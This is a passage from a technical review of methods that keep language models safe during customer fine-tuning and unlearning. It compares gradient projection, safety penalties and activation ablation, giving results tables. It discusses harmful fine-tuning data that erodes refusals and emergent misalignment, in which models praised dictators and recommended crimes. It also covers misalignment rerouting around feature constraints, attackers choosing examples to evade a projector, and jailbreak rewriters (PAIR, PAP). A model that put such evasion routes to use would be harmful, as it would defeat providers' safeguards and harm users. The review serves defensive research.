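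In the main experiments, each fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The paper names RealToxicityPrompts as the source of the projector's prompts, but the citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. A classifier judged the model's answers to harmful prompts from a different collection, BeaverTails. The table gives averages for Llama-2-7B-Chat over four tasks: film-review sentiment, news topics, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. AsFT, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), nearly reverses ordinary projection by penalising updates orthogonal to the weight change from alignment training and allowing updates along it.

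| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 34.6 |
| LoRA, no defence | 43.1 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| AsFT | 8.1 | 62.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.7 | 64.4 |

GuardSpace's higher task score may be partly due to its larger trained matrices, since it used rank 128 and the LoRA baseline used rank 8. GuardSpace also initialises A and B from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but this contributed little to safety. In the mathematics runs, the full method gave 3.6% unsafe answers, the projector alone 5.2%, and the initialisation alone 52.0%.

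As the harmful share of the mathematics data rose from 0 to 20%, unsafe answers rose from 8.8% to 60.0% with plain LoRA and from 2.4% to 20.8% with AsFT. With GuardSpace, they stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, with no upward trend. The geometry of the projection may explain this. If a harmful example resembles the stored prompts, the projector removes most of what the model would have learned from it, so more examples of the same kind add little.

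GuardSpace also performed well on four other models, but less uniformly. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, unsafe answers averaged 7.6% with GuardSpace and 53.5% with plain LoRA, compared with 6.7% before fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-9B, mixing safety examples into the training data matched GuardSpace's 2.8% rate of unsafe answers and gave higher accuracy in mathematics (76.2% against 70.2%).

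GuardSpace also protected a category of prompts missing from its sample. The researchers built a projector from hateful prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested the model on 340 prompts about disability. After fine-tuning, the model responded unsafely to two of them (0.59%), the same share as before, compared with 34.4% for plain LoRA. But all these prompts concern prejudice against social groups, so it is unclear whether a projector built from hate speech would protect refusals about weapons.

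Increasing GuardSpace's sample from 120 to 220 prompts cut the share of unsafe answers from 24.8% to 4.4%, and further prompts helped little. Accuracy in mathematics stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% throughout, so GuardSpace still left the model enough room to learn.

### Removing conflict with a safety gradient

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) protects a single direction and recalculates it at every training step. It computes a task gradient on the customer's data and a safety gradient on a small set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would harm safety, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting component from the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the result.

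Suppose the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1). Adding them gives (3, 0), and a small step along −(3, 0) leaves the safety loss unchanged. SafeGrad first removes the task gradient's conflicting component, leaving (3, 0), so the sum becomes (3, 1) and a small step along −(3, 1) lowers both losses. If the two gradients don't conflict, SafeGrad leaves the task gradient as it is.

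The safety loss measures how far the model's output probabilities on the safety examples have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original model. SafeGrad therefore combines projection with a form of replay similar to the one that Alssum and colleagues used successfully without projection.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples for ten passes, with 5% to 25% harmful data and 100 safety examples. The table gives the results for Gemma on film-review sentiment.

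| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Averaged over the three models, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 49.3% without a defence to 4.2%, and task accuracy stayed within half a point. Mixing in safety examples worked just as well when harmful data were rare, so SafeGrad's advantage appears when harmful data are more common.

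It's less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. The cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. Projection removes a share of the gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which is only 0.25% in the second case and 2.6% in the third. Removing such a small component can still matter if it points the same way at every step, but the added safety gradient probably provides much of the protection.

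With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad left 4.6% of answers unsafe. The figure rose to 31.5% when Yi and colleagues kept the projection rule but replaced the safety loss, which compares output probabilities, with ordinary training on refusals. Running the original loss without projection would separate the effect of the loss from that of the projection.

The training also used AdamW, a version of Adam, so the optimizer may have reintroduced some of the removed component. Yi and colleagues show that the cosine between the projected gradient and the safety gradient is zero, but this result applies to the gradient, not the optimizer's step. SafeGrad used nearly four times the computing resources of undefended training, largely because of the frozen copy.

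In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) remove conflict with several safety directions instead of one. They find that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, task gradients spread over many more dimensions, and the two often oppose each other. One safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction. This fits the single-example repair described earlier, where Zhang and colleagues found that different safety examples may push a model in almost the same direction.

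Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) removes the components of the task gradient that conflict with this subspace. Task training provably still converges, and safety can drift only by a limited amount, which is a weaker guarantee than GuardSpace's guarantee of no change on stored activations. In experiments, SPF kept task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even after adversarial fine-tuning. It also withstood long fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a refusal.

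### Several fine-tuning runs in a row

A model may be customized more than once. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 examples and three passes for each. None of the training data were deliberately harmful.

SafeAnchor measures how sensitive the model's safe responses are to each direction in its LoRA weights, using 500 examples that include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It protects the directions that account for 90% of the measured sensitivity by projecting the task gradient away from them, less strictly in layers where the total sensitivity is low. It updates the protected directions after each domain.

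The method also has two parts that don't depend on projection. It penalises changes to the model's output probabilities on the safety examples, and it checks refusals after each domain, running extra safety training if they have dropped by more than 5%. Over five repetitions of the three-domain sequence, the extra training was needed only three times.

The table gives the final scores for Llama. The safety score averages the refusal rate on HarmBench (a set of harmful prompts), truthfulness, and freedom from social bias. The task score covers all three domains.

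| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| LoRA, no defence | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| Mixing in safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

On Mistral, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 without a defence and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. These composite scores are hard to interpret, because refusals make up only a third of them. Even if the other two parts were perfect, Llama's starting score of 91.4 would also imply at least 74% on the truthfulness test, which seems high for this model.

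SafeGrad did much worse here than in its original experiments. This is understandable because its projection acts only when gradients conflict, and Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict, on average, in clean data. Guo and colleagues also say they recomputed SafeGrad's safety gradient "per domain step". If that means once per domain instead of at every training step, they tested a weaker version.

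SafeAnchor's projection may miss some important directions at the start. LoRA normally begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. While B is zero, changing A has no effect on the output, so A's measured sensitivity is zero and the projection protects nothing in it. If SafeAnchor takes its first measurement at that point, the medical training can change A freely, and only the penalty and the later check would limit the damage. SafeAnchor also passes its projected gradients to AdamW with weight decay, so both of the leaks described earlier can occur.

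### Protecting general abilities during safety training

Some researchers use projection in the opposite direction, to keep safety training from damaging a model's other skills. OGPSA, from *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, is one such method. NSPO applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, projecting safety gradients into the null space of general tasks.

Projection limits how safety training changes the weights, in order to protect general skills. Later training on general tasks can still weaken the refusals, because they can depend on weights which that training is free to change. Suppose a model refuses when w₁ + w₂ is large, and its skill in mathematics depends only on w₁. Safety training with projection leaves w₁ alone and raises w₂ until the model refuses. If a customer's mathematics training later lowers w₁, the sum falls and the refusal weakens, even though w₂ hasn't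 changed.

OGPSA and NSPO therefore need a separate test of durability, because scores for safety and general ability straight after safety training don't measure it. Guo and colleagues say OGPSA addresses the inverse of their own problem, and they know of no earlier study that addresses safety over a sequence of fine-tuning runs. Researchers could test durability directly by safety-training two copies of a model, one with the projection and one without, then fine-tuning both on the same customer data and comparing how quickly their refusals weaken.

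### How demanding the tests were

The three defences with detailed results faced quite different conditions.

| | GuardSpace | SafeGrad | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it projects | LoRA update in every layer | Task gradient, when it conflicts with safety | Task gradient for the LoRA weights |
| Data behind the protected directions | 520 harmful prompts | 100 safety examples | 500 safe responses |
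| When the directions change | Never | Every step | After each domain |
| Harmful share of training data | 0–20% | 5–25% | 0% |
| Training examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 in three runs |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 10 | 3 per run |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 (LoRA baseline) | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

GuardSpace has the best evidence on unfamiliar prompts, because it was tested on a held-out category and several outside collections. Results on one of these collections, HEx-PHI, conflicted. A classifier flagged 18.8% of GuardSpace's answers as unsafe and 12.7% of AsFT's, but GuardSpace did better on a separate measure of attack success, at 3.3% against 13.6%. SafeGrad's test prompts were much more familiar, because they came from versions of BeaverTails, as did its harmful training data and safety examples.

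SafeAnchor was tested with the most training, about 2,800 steps at 20 times SafeGrad's learning rate. This probably helps explain why undefended models lost so much safety on harmless data in the SafeAnchor experiment. In the GuardSpace experiments, training on 1,000 clean mathematics problems raised Llama's unsafe answers only from 4.4% to 8.8%. The main experiments on GuardSpace and SafeGrad don't show that either can withstand as much training as SafeAnchor did. SafeAnchor's main results don't cover deliberately harmful data.

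The tests of GuardSpace and SafeGrad used harmful examples from existing collections, not examples chosen to get past the projection. This matters most for GuardSpace, whose results stayed flat up to 20% harmful data. Those results show that it can withstand many examples resembling its stored prompts, but an attacker who knew about the projector would look for a few examples that didn't resemble those prompts.

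Testing only with plain harmful prompts can also overstate how well a defence works. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless mathematics problems with a defence called WSR-Tune. The model then refused every plain harmful prompt in the test. But 9.6% of attacks succeeded when a program called PAIR rewrote the prompts, and 18.0% succeeded with PAP, which rewrites them to be more persuasive. A model trained with safety examples mixed in instead also refused every plain prompt, but 35.0% of PAP attacks on it succeeded.

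Even the ranking of the methods changes from one paper to another. In the GuardSpace experiments, AsFT reached 26.0% accuracy in mathematics, slightly above undefended LoRA's 23.8%. When Kim and colleagues tested AsFT on the same model, accuracy was 19.7%, compared with 41.2% for undefended training. But on Qwen-2.5-7B, they found AsFT more accurate than undefended training. The two groups used different training settings and prompted the model differently. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than 30 methods for repairing or preserving safety, and note that researchers usually test each one on its own damaged model with its own judge.

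A model that gives few unsafe answers may also refuse questions needlessly. The GuardSpace paper presents as a success an example in which the protected model refuses to tell someone how to be a grinch at Christmas. Llama-2-7B-Chat may well have refused that question before fine-tuning too. Projection preserves the original behaviour, including any excessive caution, and measuring accuracy in mathematics or news classification wouldn't detect needless refusals.

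### Good scores without a separate safety subspace

These results are compatible with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that safety has no linear subspace of its own, because a projection defence doesn't need one. It has to cover the prompts whose answers should stay fixed and leave enough other directions for the customer's task.

Take a layer whose inputs represent ordinary language, harmful content and mathematics. A harmful prompt is (1, 1, 0) and a mathematics problem is (1, 0, 1). They overlap, because both use ordinary language. If the provider protects the harmful prompt, training on the mathematics problem can still move the weights along

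(1, 0, 1) − ½(1, 1, 0) = (½, −½, 1).

After projection, the mathematics problem keeps 75% of its original squared length, so the model learns mathematics at three quarters of the usual speed while its output on the harmful prompt stays exactly the same. Half of the protected direction's squared length represents ordinary language, so the direction isn't specific to safety. On a larger scale, GuardSpace likewise protects everything its harmful prompts share with other text, as well as whatever makes them harmful.

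The low-rank findings are also compatible with overlap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues find that safety gradients occupy few dimensions, but mathematics could depend on some of the same dimensions. Seth and colleagues therefore treat the low-rank account as contested, and designed their software library so that developers can test it on their own models.

SafeGrad and SafeAnchor rely even less on a separate subspace, because they keep training the model towards its original responses. If a task update weakens a refusal, the safety loss can restore it along any available direction. This also weakens the objection that curvature makes a fixed subspace outdated, since the safety loss depends on the model's current outputs.

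Kim and colleagues accept that safety and useful skills overlap, but argue that the amount of interference depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. WSR-Tune rotates each weight matrix to match the main directions of the activations on harmful prompts, then freezes the tenth of the rotated weights to which the safety loss is most sensitive. The rotation changes which combinations of the original weights stay frozen, without changing what the model computes.

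On Llama-2-7B-Chat, choosing the most sensitive weights without rotating them cut the average attack success rate from 20.8% to 9.2%. Adding the rotation lowered it to 6.9%, but mathematics accuracy dropped from 40.4% to 39.0%. The benefit of rotation was therefore modest on this model. It was larger on a Llama-2-7B model that Kim and colleagues had safety-trained themselves, where freezing 10% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 34.0% without the rotation and 14.7% with it.

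Overlap should cause more trouble when the customer's subject is close to what the model refuses. Film reviews, news topics and school mathematics have little in common with requests for weapons or malware. SafeAnchor's medical, legal and programming data are somewhat closer, but the task score on them was only 1.3 points below undefended training. A harder case would be a customer teaching the model network security while the provider protects its refusals about hacking.

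## Relearning through features the constraint does not cover

Training can get past a constraint even without an attacker's help, because a network can usually produce the same behaviour in several ways. If a constraint blocks one of them, training continues along the remaining directions, which may lead to the same behaviour through other features or layers. This is rerouting, and it differs from leakage because the constraint still holds when the behaviour returns.

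Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, point out that this is a risk for providers, because a customer could end up with a broadly misaligned model and the training data alone might not reveal it.

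Emergent misalignment is useful for studying constraints because the training data contain no bad answers to the test questions. Researchers can therefore check separately whether a constraint stops the behaviour from spreading and whether the model still learns the narrow task.

### Three places to block a direction

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, p and q, and p carries the misaligned behaviour. An early layer writes p = a and q = b. A frozen middle layer adds q to p. The last layer multiplies p by c, so the output is c(a + b). At the start, a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 1, so the output is 0.1. The training data push it towards 1.

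A developer could block p in the early layer's weight updates, in the gradient that passes back through the network, or in the activation itself. The table shows which of the three weights can still change during training.

| What the developer removes along p | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early layer's weight update | blocked | free | free |
| The gradient passing back through p | blocked | blocked | free |
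| The activation | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Projecting the weight update applies the earlier rule rᵀΔW = 0. This holds a constant, but b can still rise to 0.9, and the middle layer then brings p to 1. Removing the gradient at p in every layer also holds b constant, since b affects the output only through p. The last layer can still raise c from 1 to 10, because the gradient for c depends on the value of p, which is 0.1. Setting p to zero removes that gradient too.

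If the last layer also read q, even slightly, training could raise the output without using p, and none of the three constraints would prevent it.

### Activations and weight updates in Qwen2.5-14B

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked the same directions in activations and in weight updates. To find them, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Because only the prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. From these differences, Nadaf took up to four directions at each of three middle layers, where an activation has 5,120 dimensions. These directions form the persona subspace. When Nadaf added its leading direction to the untouched model's activations, up to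 45.4% of answers were misaligned, so the direction influences the behaviour.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. The table gives the percentage of answers to general questions that were misaligned and the percentage of answers in the training domain that showed the intended bad behaviour.

| Constraint during training | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
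| None | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| None, two kinds of matrix trained | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6 | 81.9 |
| Only persona subspace kept in weight gradient | 11.5 | 50.7 |

The first three runs trained seven kinds of matrix in each layer, while the last three trained only the two kinds that write a layer's results back into the main activation. Each constraint should therefore be compared with the unconstrained run in its own group, and the table isn't a clean comparison of activations and weights. Within its group, the weight-gradient projection had no visible effect on misalignment.

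The last row suggests that the blocked directions were useful but replaceable. Training confined to at most 12 output directions still produced some misalignment, but training with those directions blocked produced as much as unconstrained training. The 11.5% may overstate how much misalignment the 12 directions can produce on their own, because Nadaf filtered the gradient before passing it to Adam, which could have moved the weights outside those directions.

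Nadaf also removed the persona directions from what the weight matrices write, without further training. When the subspace was extracted again from the edited model's activations, about 97% of it still lay in the same directions, so removing a direction from what these matrices write evidently doesn't remove it from the activations.

A constraint on weights can do little to reduce misaligned answers even when its directions come from weights. Nadaf built an eight-dimensional "write core" from the weight changes of three published misaligned models, then prevented a new fine-tuning run from writing into it. Movement in the core fell to about the level expected by chance, so the constraint held, but misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

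Nadaf also used a finer measure, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. Blocking the write core lowered this difference by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace, but the result was borderline when Nadaf treated related prompts as one observation (p = 0.052). The constraint also made the model much worse at portraying a competent bad character on request. Even the directions that earlier misaligned models had used were mostly unnecessary.

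The activation projection looks far stronger. Even after a second pass through the data, 0.02% of answers were misaligned with it, compared with 25.3% without it. But the model also showed none of the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn. Nadaf scored both outcomes on the same alignment scale, so anything that raised alignment generally would lower both. The projection may have removed either misalignment or the model's capacity to take on any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control because it carries much less of the model's normal activation. These results all come from a single model.

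Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model, the rate fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either the model had other ways of expressing the behaviour by then, or removing the subspace at that stage is a weaker intervention.

### Separating the activation from the gradient

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) also projects directions out of activations during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run on insecure code, then picked out the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts. Misalignment fell 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Projecting activations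 therefore doesn't always destroy the narrow skill. Reckless financial advice may be closer to a bad persona than faulty code is.

The developers remove the projection once training ends, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model's tendency to give bad advice is p + q, where p is normally −1 because the model is careful, and q starts at 0. If training holds p at 0 and aims for a total of 1, q rises to 1. When the projection is removed, p returns to −1 and the total is 0. The model then looks much safer than one trained normally, even though training reached its target.

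In this example, zeroing p pushes the model towards bad advice during training, so the weights have less to learn. The same effect could have helped in Nadaf's runs, because Nadaf also removed the projection before testing. Testing the trained model with the projection still in place would help settle whether it did.

After a reader raised this concern, the CAFT researchers tested the effects on activations and gradients separately. Removing the directions from the activations while letting gradients pass through them worked almost as well as full CAFT in one model, but didn't reduce misalignment at all in the other. Removing only the gradients recovered most of the benefit in the second model but didn't work in the first.

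They tentatively suggest two possible reasons why gradient removal failed. Later layers may have learned to read more from the existing directions, as c does in the earlier example, or training may have used different misaligned directions. In the model where gradient removal worked, perhaps no other misaligned direction was easy enough to learn.

Their gradient removal is also stricter than Nadaf's filter. It blocks the training signal that reaches earlier layers through the chosen directions, so it holds both a and b fixed in the example, whereas a filter on weight updates holds only a fixed. This may be part of why it succeeded in one model while Nadaf's filter had no effect.

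### One direction in weight space

A research poster by Kaczér, Karimi and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, describes the method closest to ordinary gradient projection. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its instruction-trained version and called the difference the alignment vector. During LoRA training, they removed the gradient's component along this vector. In their preliminary results, neither emergent misalignment nor performance on harmless tasks changed.

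This is the crude rule v·Δθ = 0 discussed earlier, and it still lets the weights move in nearly every direction. The poster lists projection with several vectors as work in progress. Gradient projection isn't among the four methods in the group's August 2025 paper. The table gives that paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four kinds of bad training data.

| Method | Average fall in emergent misalignment |
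|---|---|
| Penalty on changes in output probabilities | 91.5% |
| Mixing in 5% safe examples | 87.1% |
| Safe LoRA (projection after training) | about 45% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | almost none |

Kaczér and colleagues call Safe LoRA's effect slight, but it ranged from a 22% reduction on legal advice to a 70% reduction on medical advice. The activation penalty hardly affected the narrow task either, so it was probably too weak to constrain much.

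The output penalty has an advantage over every method that blocks chosen features. It measures the model's output, so the model can't avoid it by switching to other features, at least on the text where it applies. But the penalty also interferes with learning it isn't meant to prevent. Models trained with it kept only 42% of the narrow behaviour and failed completely at arithmetic problems in which the symbols had swapped meanings, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning solved 30% to 38% of these problems. Mixing in safe examples interfered with neither task, though it made answers less coherent on one of the datasets.

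### Misalignment that returns around a penalty

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of rerouting. It used a sparse autoencoder to find features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, whose strength had changed in a misaligned copy of the model. It then kept the 20 features that could make the original model misbehave when pushed in one direction and make the misaligned copy behave better when pushed in the other.

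During fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it adds to the loss

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's current strength, z₀ is its strength in the frozen copy and λ sets the size of the penalty. If z₀ is 0.2 and z rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.09λ. If z falls to 0.1, there is no penalty. Features that fall with misalignment get the reverse treatment.

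After one pass of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence.

Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the researchers trained on other subjects. Across six domains, a strong penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average, and the strongest settings cut it by about 95%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. The models still learned the narrow bad behaviour almost as well as they did without the penalty, which they could not do under Nadaf's activation projection.

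But when training continued for more passes over the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One model trained for two passes with λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how it had come back:

- The penalty term stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not regained their strength.
- Misalignment still returned when they froze every layer above 20, so it didn't depend on later layers learning to work around the constraint.
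- As the retrained model wrote its answers, they replaced its layer-20 activation at each new token with the original model's activation on the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to zero. None of the answers became incoherent, and 2% were refusals.
- A new search of layer 20 found other features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, with about 60% of the original features' average effect.

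Replacing the activation, known as activation patching, changes the whole layer at once, so it shows that the misaligned signal passes through layer 20 but not which features carry it. Together with the other results, it makes a good case that training moved the behaviour into different features of the same layer or earlier ones. The features could also have changed meaning during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately. That is weak evidence, since accurate reconstruction doesn't show that each feature still plays the same role.

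They then penalised a combined set of 100 features, including some found in the retrained model. Misalignment was lower at every stage of training, but it still returned. The constraint only slowed relearning, as projection did with the paraphrase. A large model can learn a lot in a small share of its directions, so there may be many more features through which it could relearn the behaviour.

Nadaf contrasts this with the persona projection, which held through a second pass, and notes that BLOCK-EM only penalises movement where a projection forbids it. That difference does not fully explain the result, because BLOCK-EM's penalty term was near zero, which means the blocked features stayed suppressed. Whether the model learned the narrow task may matter more. The BLOCK-EM models kept learning to give bad advice, so training kept reinforcing any feature that helped with it, whereas Nadaf's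 model showed no sign of having learned the bad advice.

### A shortcut that projection did suppress

Projecting weight updates worked very well in one recent case. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Ordinary fine-tuning also teaches these models the shortcut of guessing the answer from the wording of the question and options, without using the video.

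VETO is close to GPM. It runs 400 questions through the original model without their videos and collects the activations that enter each weight matrix. It then protects their strongest directions, with GPM's threshold set at 95%, and projects the LoRA update after every optimizer step. VETO uses the projection to stop the model from learning anything new from text alone, rather than to preserve an old skill as GPM does.

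The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent. Guessing would score about 26%. The original model scores below that without the video because the researchers removed questions it could reliably answer from the text.

| Training | With video | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.1 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 |
| Random subspace blocked | 89.6 | 49.6 |
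| Text subspace removed at the start only | 88.7 | 49.2 |
| Text subspace removed once, after training | 82.4 | 21.6 |
| VETO, after every step | 89.2 | 25.3 |

VETO removed most of the shortcut with almost no loss of accuracy. On Perception Test, a set of videos and questions unlike the training data, it scored 64.3%, compared with 61.1% for both the original model and ordinary fine-tuning.

Several differences could explain why this projection succeeded where Nadaf's weight filter failed. VETO blocks an average of 250 of about 3,600 input directions in each of 168 matrices, while Nadaf's filter blocked at most 12 output directions. The number of blocked directions matters, because blocking 99% of the squared length instead of 95% cut the gain in text-only accuracy from 6.0 points to 1.1, with no loss of accuracy on the full task.

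VETO also constrains which inputs each matrix responds to, whereas Nadaf constrained each matrix's outputs. VETO therefore has the same layer-by-layer guarantee as GPM for text-only activations inside the protected subspace. Shin and colleagues measured practically no leakage because VETO applies the projection after the optimizer step.

They acknowledge that the subspace may not cover the whole shortcut, and one of their tests suggests that the model may have learned a little of it through other features. In this test, they left the video in the input but prevented the model from using it when processing the text. The VETO model scored 30.2%, about 5 points more than with no video, while the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one scored nearly the same either way. Including a video slightly shifts the text's activations, and VETO may have allowed the model to learn part of the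 shortcut from these shifted activations.

The most important difference for safety is that once VETO blocked the shortcut, the model could still reduce its loss by using the video to reach the right answer, as the developers wanted. A customer's harmful examples offer no such alternative, because the harmful answer is itself the target. GuardSpace applies nearly the same projection to harmful prompts, but on a harmful prompt that its subspace doesn't cover, every remaining way of reducing the loss makes the model more likely to comply.

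## Relearning tests on removed knowledge

Constraints on fine-tuning leave the knowledge that a behaviour depends on in the weights, so training may still bring the behaviour back in a way the constraints don't block. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge before fine-tuning. Some unlearning methods use orthogonality to keep the knowledge from returning, either when the developer later deletes other knowledge or when other people train the model.

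### Deletions that undo earlier deletions

A developer who receives deletion requests one after another has to unlearn repeatedly, and each round is further training. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how later rounds affect earlier ones in LLaMA2-7B, using gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. Unlearning biology cut the model's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy then rose to 41.1% after the model unlearned chemistry, and to 44.7% after it unlearned physics. The model had regained 30% of the lost accuracy without being retrained on biology. In most layers, the unlearning gradients for biology and chemistry pointed in partly opposite directions, so unlearning chemistry partly reversed the unlearning of biology.

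Image classifiers can recover deleted knowledge even faster. Feng and colleagues removed 20 of 100 classes at a time from a model trained on ImageNet photographs. With DER, a method that replays old examples, accuracy on the first 20 classes fell to 10.4%, then climbed to 50.8% after the second deletion. Their own method, FG-OrIU, uses orthogonal projections and kept accuracy on previously deleted classes at or below 0.1%. But GS-LoRA, which lacks these projections, kept it at or below 1.1%, so orthogonality isn't the only way to prevent this recovery.

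Feng and colleagues also ran a limited relearning test on face recognition. They froze the unlearned network except for its last layer, which they replaced and trained on all the classes, including the deleted ones. Networks unlearned with rival methods regained 15% to 70% of their original accuracy on the deleted classes, while those unlearned with FG-OrIU regained almost none. This is good evidence that a simple classifier can't identify the deleted classes from the network's features, but it doesn't establish their claim that the forgetting is irreversible, because full fine-tuning could change those features.

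*Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* adapts OGD to language models. Its method, ONPO, stores gradients from earlier unlearning requests and removes the components of later updates that lie along them. ONPO builds on negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to a reference model. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, ONPO balanced forgetting and usefulness better than NPO or gradient ascent. These results concern later deletions, not relearning.

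### Protecting a deletion with stored activations

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, follow GPM instead. Their method, COP, records the activations that each forget set produces after unlearning and keeps the strongest directions as the columns of a matrix V. On later requests, it removes the components of each layer's gradient along those directions.

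FG-OrIU steers updates towards the directions used by deleted classes, whereas COP keeps later updates out of those directions. COP projects the whole gradient, including the part from the retain set, because training on retained data could restore deleted material. The projection also stops later requests from pushing an old deletion further than necessary, which would damage the model.

The output on a deleted example never changes if COP's directions cover every activation of that example and the other conditions of the exact layer-by-layer guarantee hold. Belieni and colleagues relaxed these conditions in their experiments. They stored at most 256 directions per request in each layer, left the embeddings and normalisation scales unprojected, and let AdamW rescale the gradient after projection.

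They trained Llama-3.2-1B to forget ten TOFU authors in five requests. The table gives the results after the fifth request. Utility runs from 0 to 1 and was 0.599 before unlearning. Answer overlap measures how closely the model's answers about deleted authors match the correct answers, and was 0.83 before unlearning. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and IDK trains the model to decline the questions.

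| Unlearning method | Utility without COP | Utility with COP | Overlap without COP | Overlap with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| IDK | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP mainly prevented damage to the rest of the model. Little removed knowledge returned even without COP, since overlap still fell over the five requests. These scores average over all the authors deleted so far, though, so they could miss the return of one early author.

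On real people, whom the 3-billion-parameter model knew from pretraining, COP raised final utility from 0.620 to 0.720 with SimNPO and made almost no difference with NPO. Belieni and colleagues ran no relearning or extraction attacks, and they caution against treating COP as a certified deletion mechanism.

COP can also run out of unprotected directions. Most weight matrices in the 1B model take 2,048 inputs, so eight requests that each protect 256 directions could use them all. A new request can fail sooner if it resembles an old one, because its activations may already lie in the protected subspace. The developer then can't unlearn the new material without disturbing the old deletion.

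### Placing the edit where ordinary training doesn't reach

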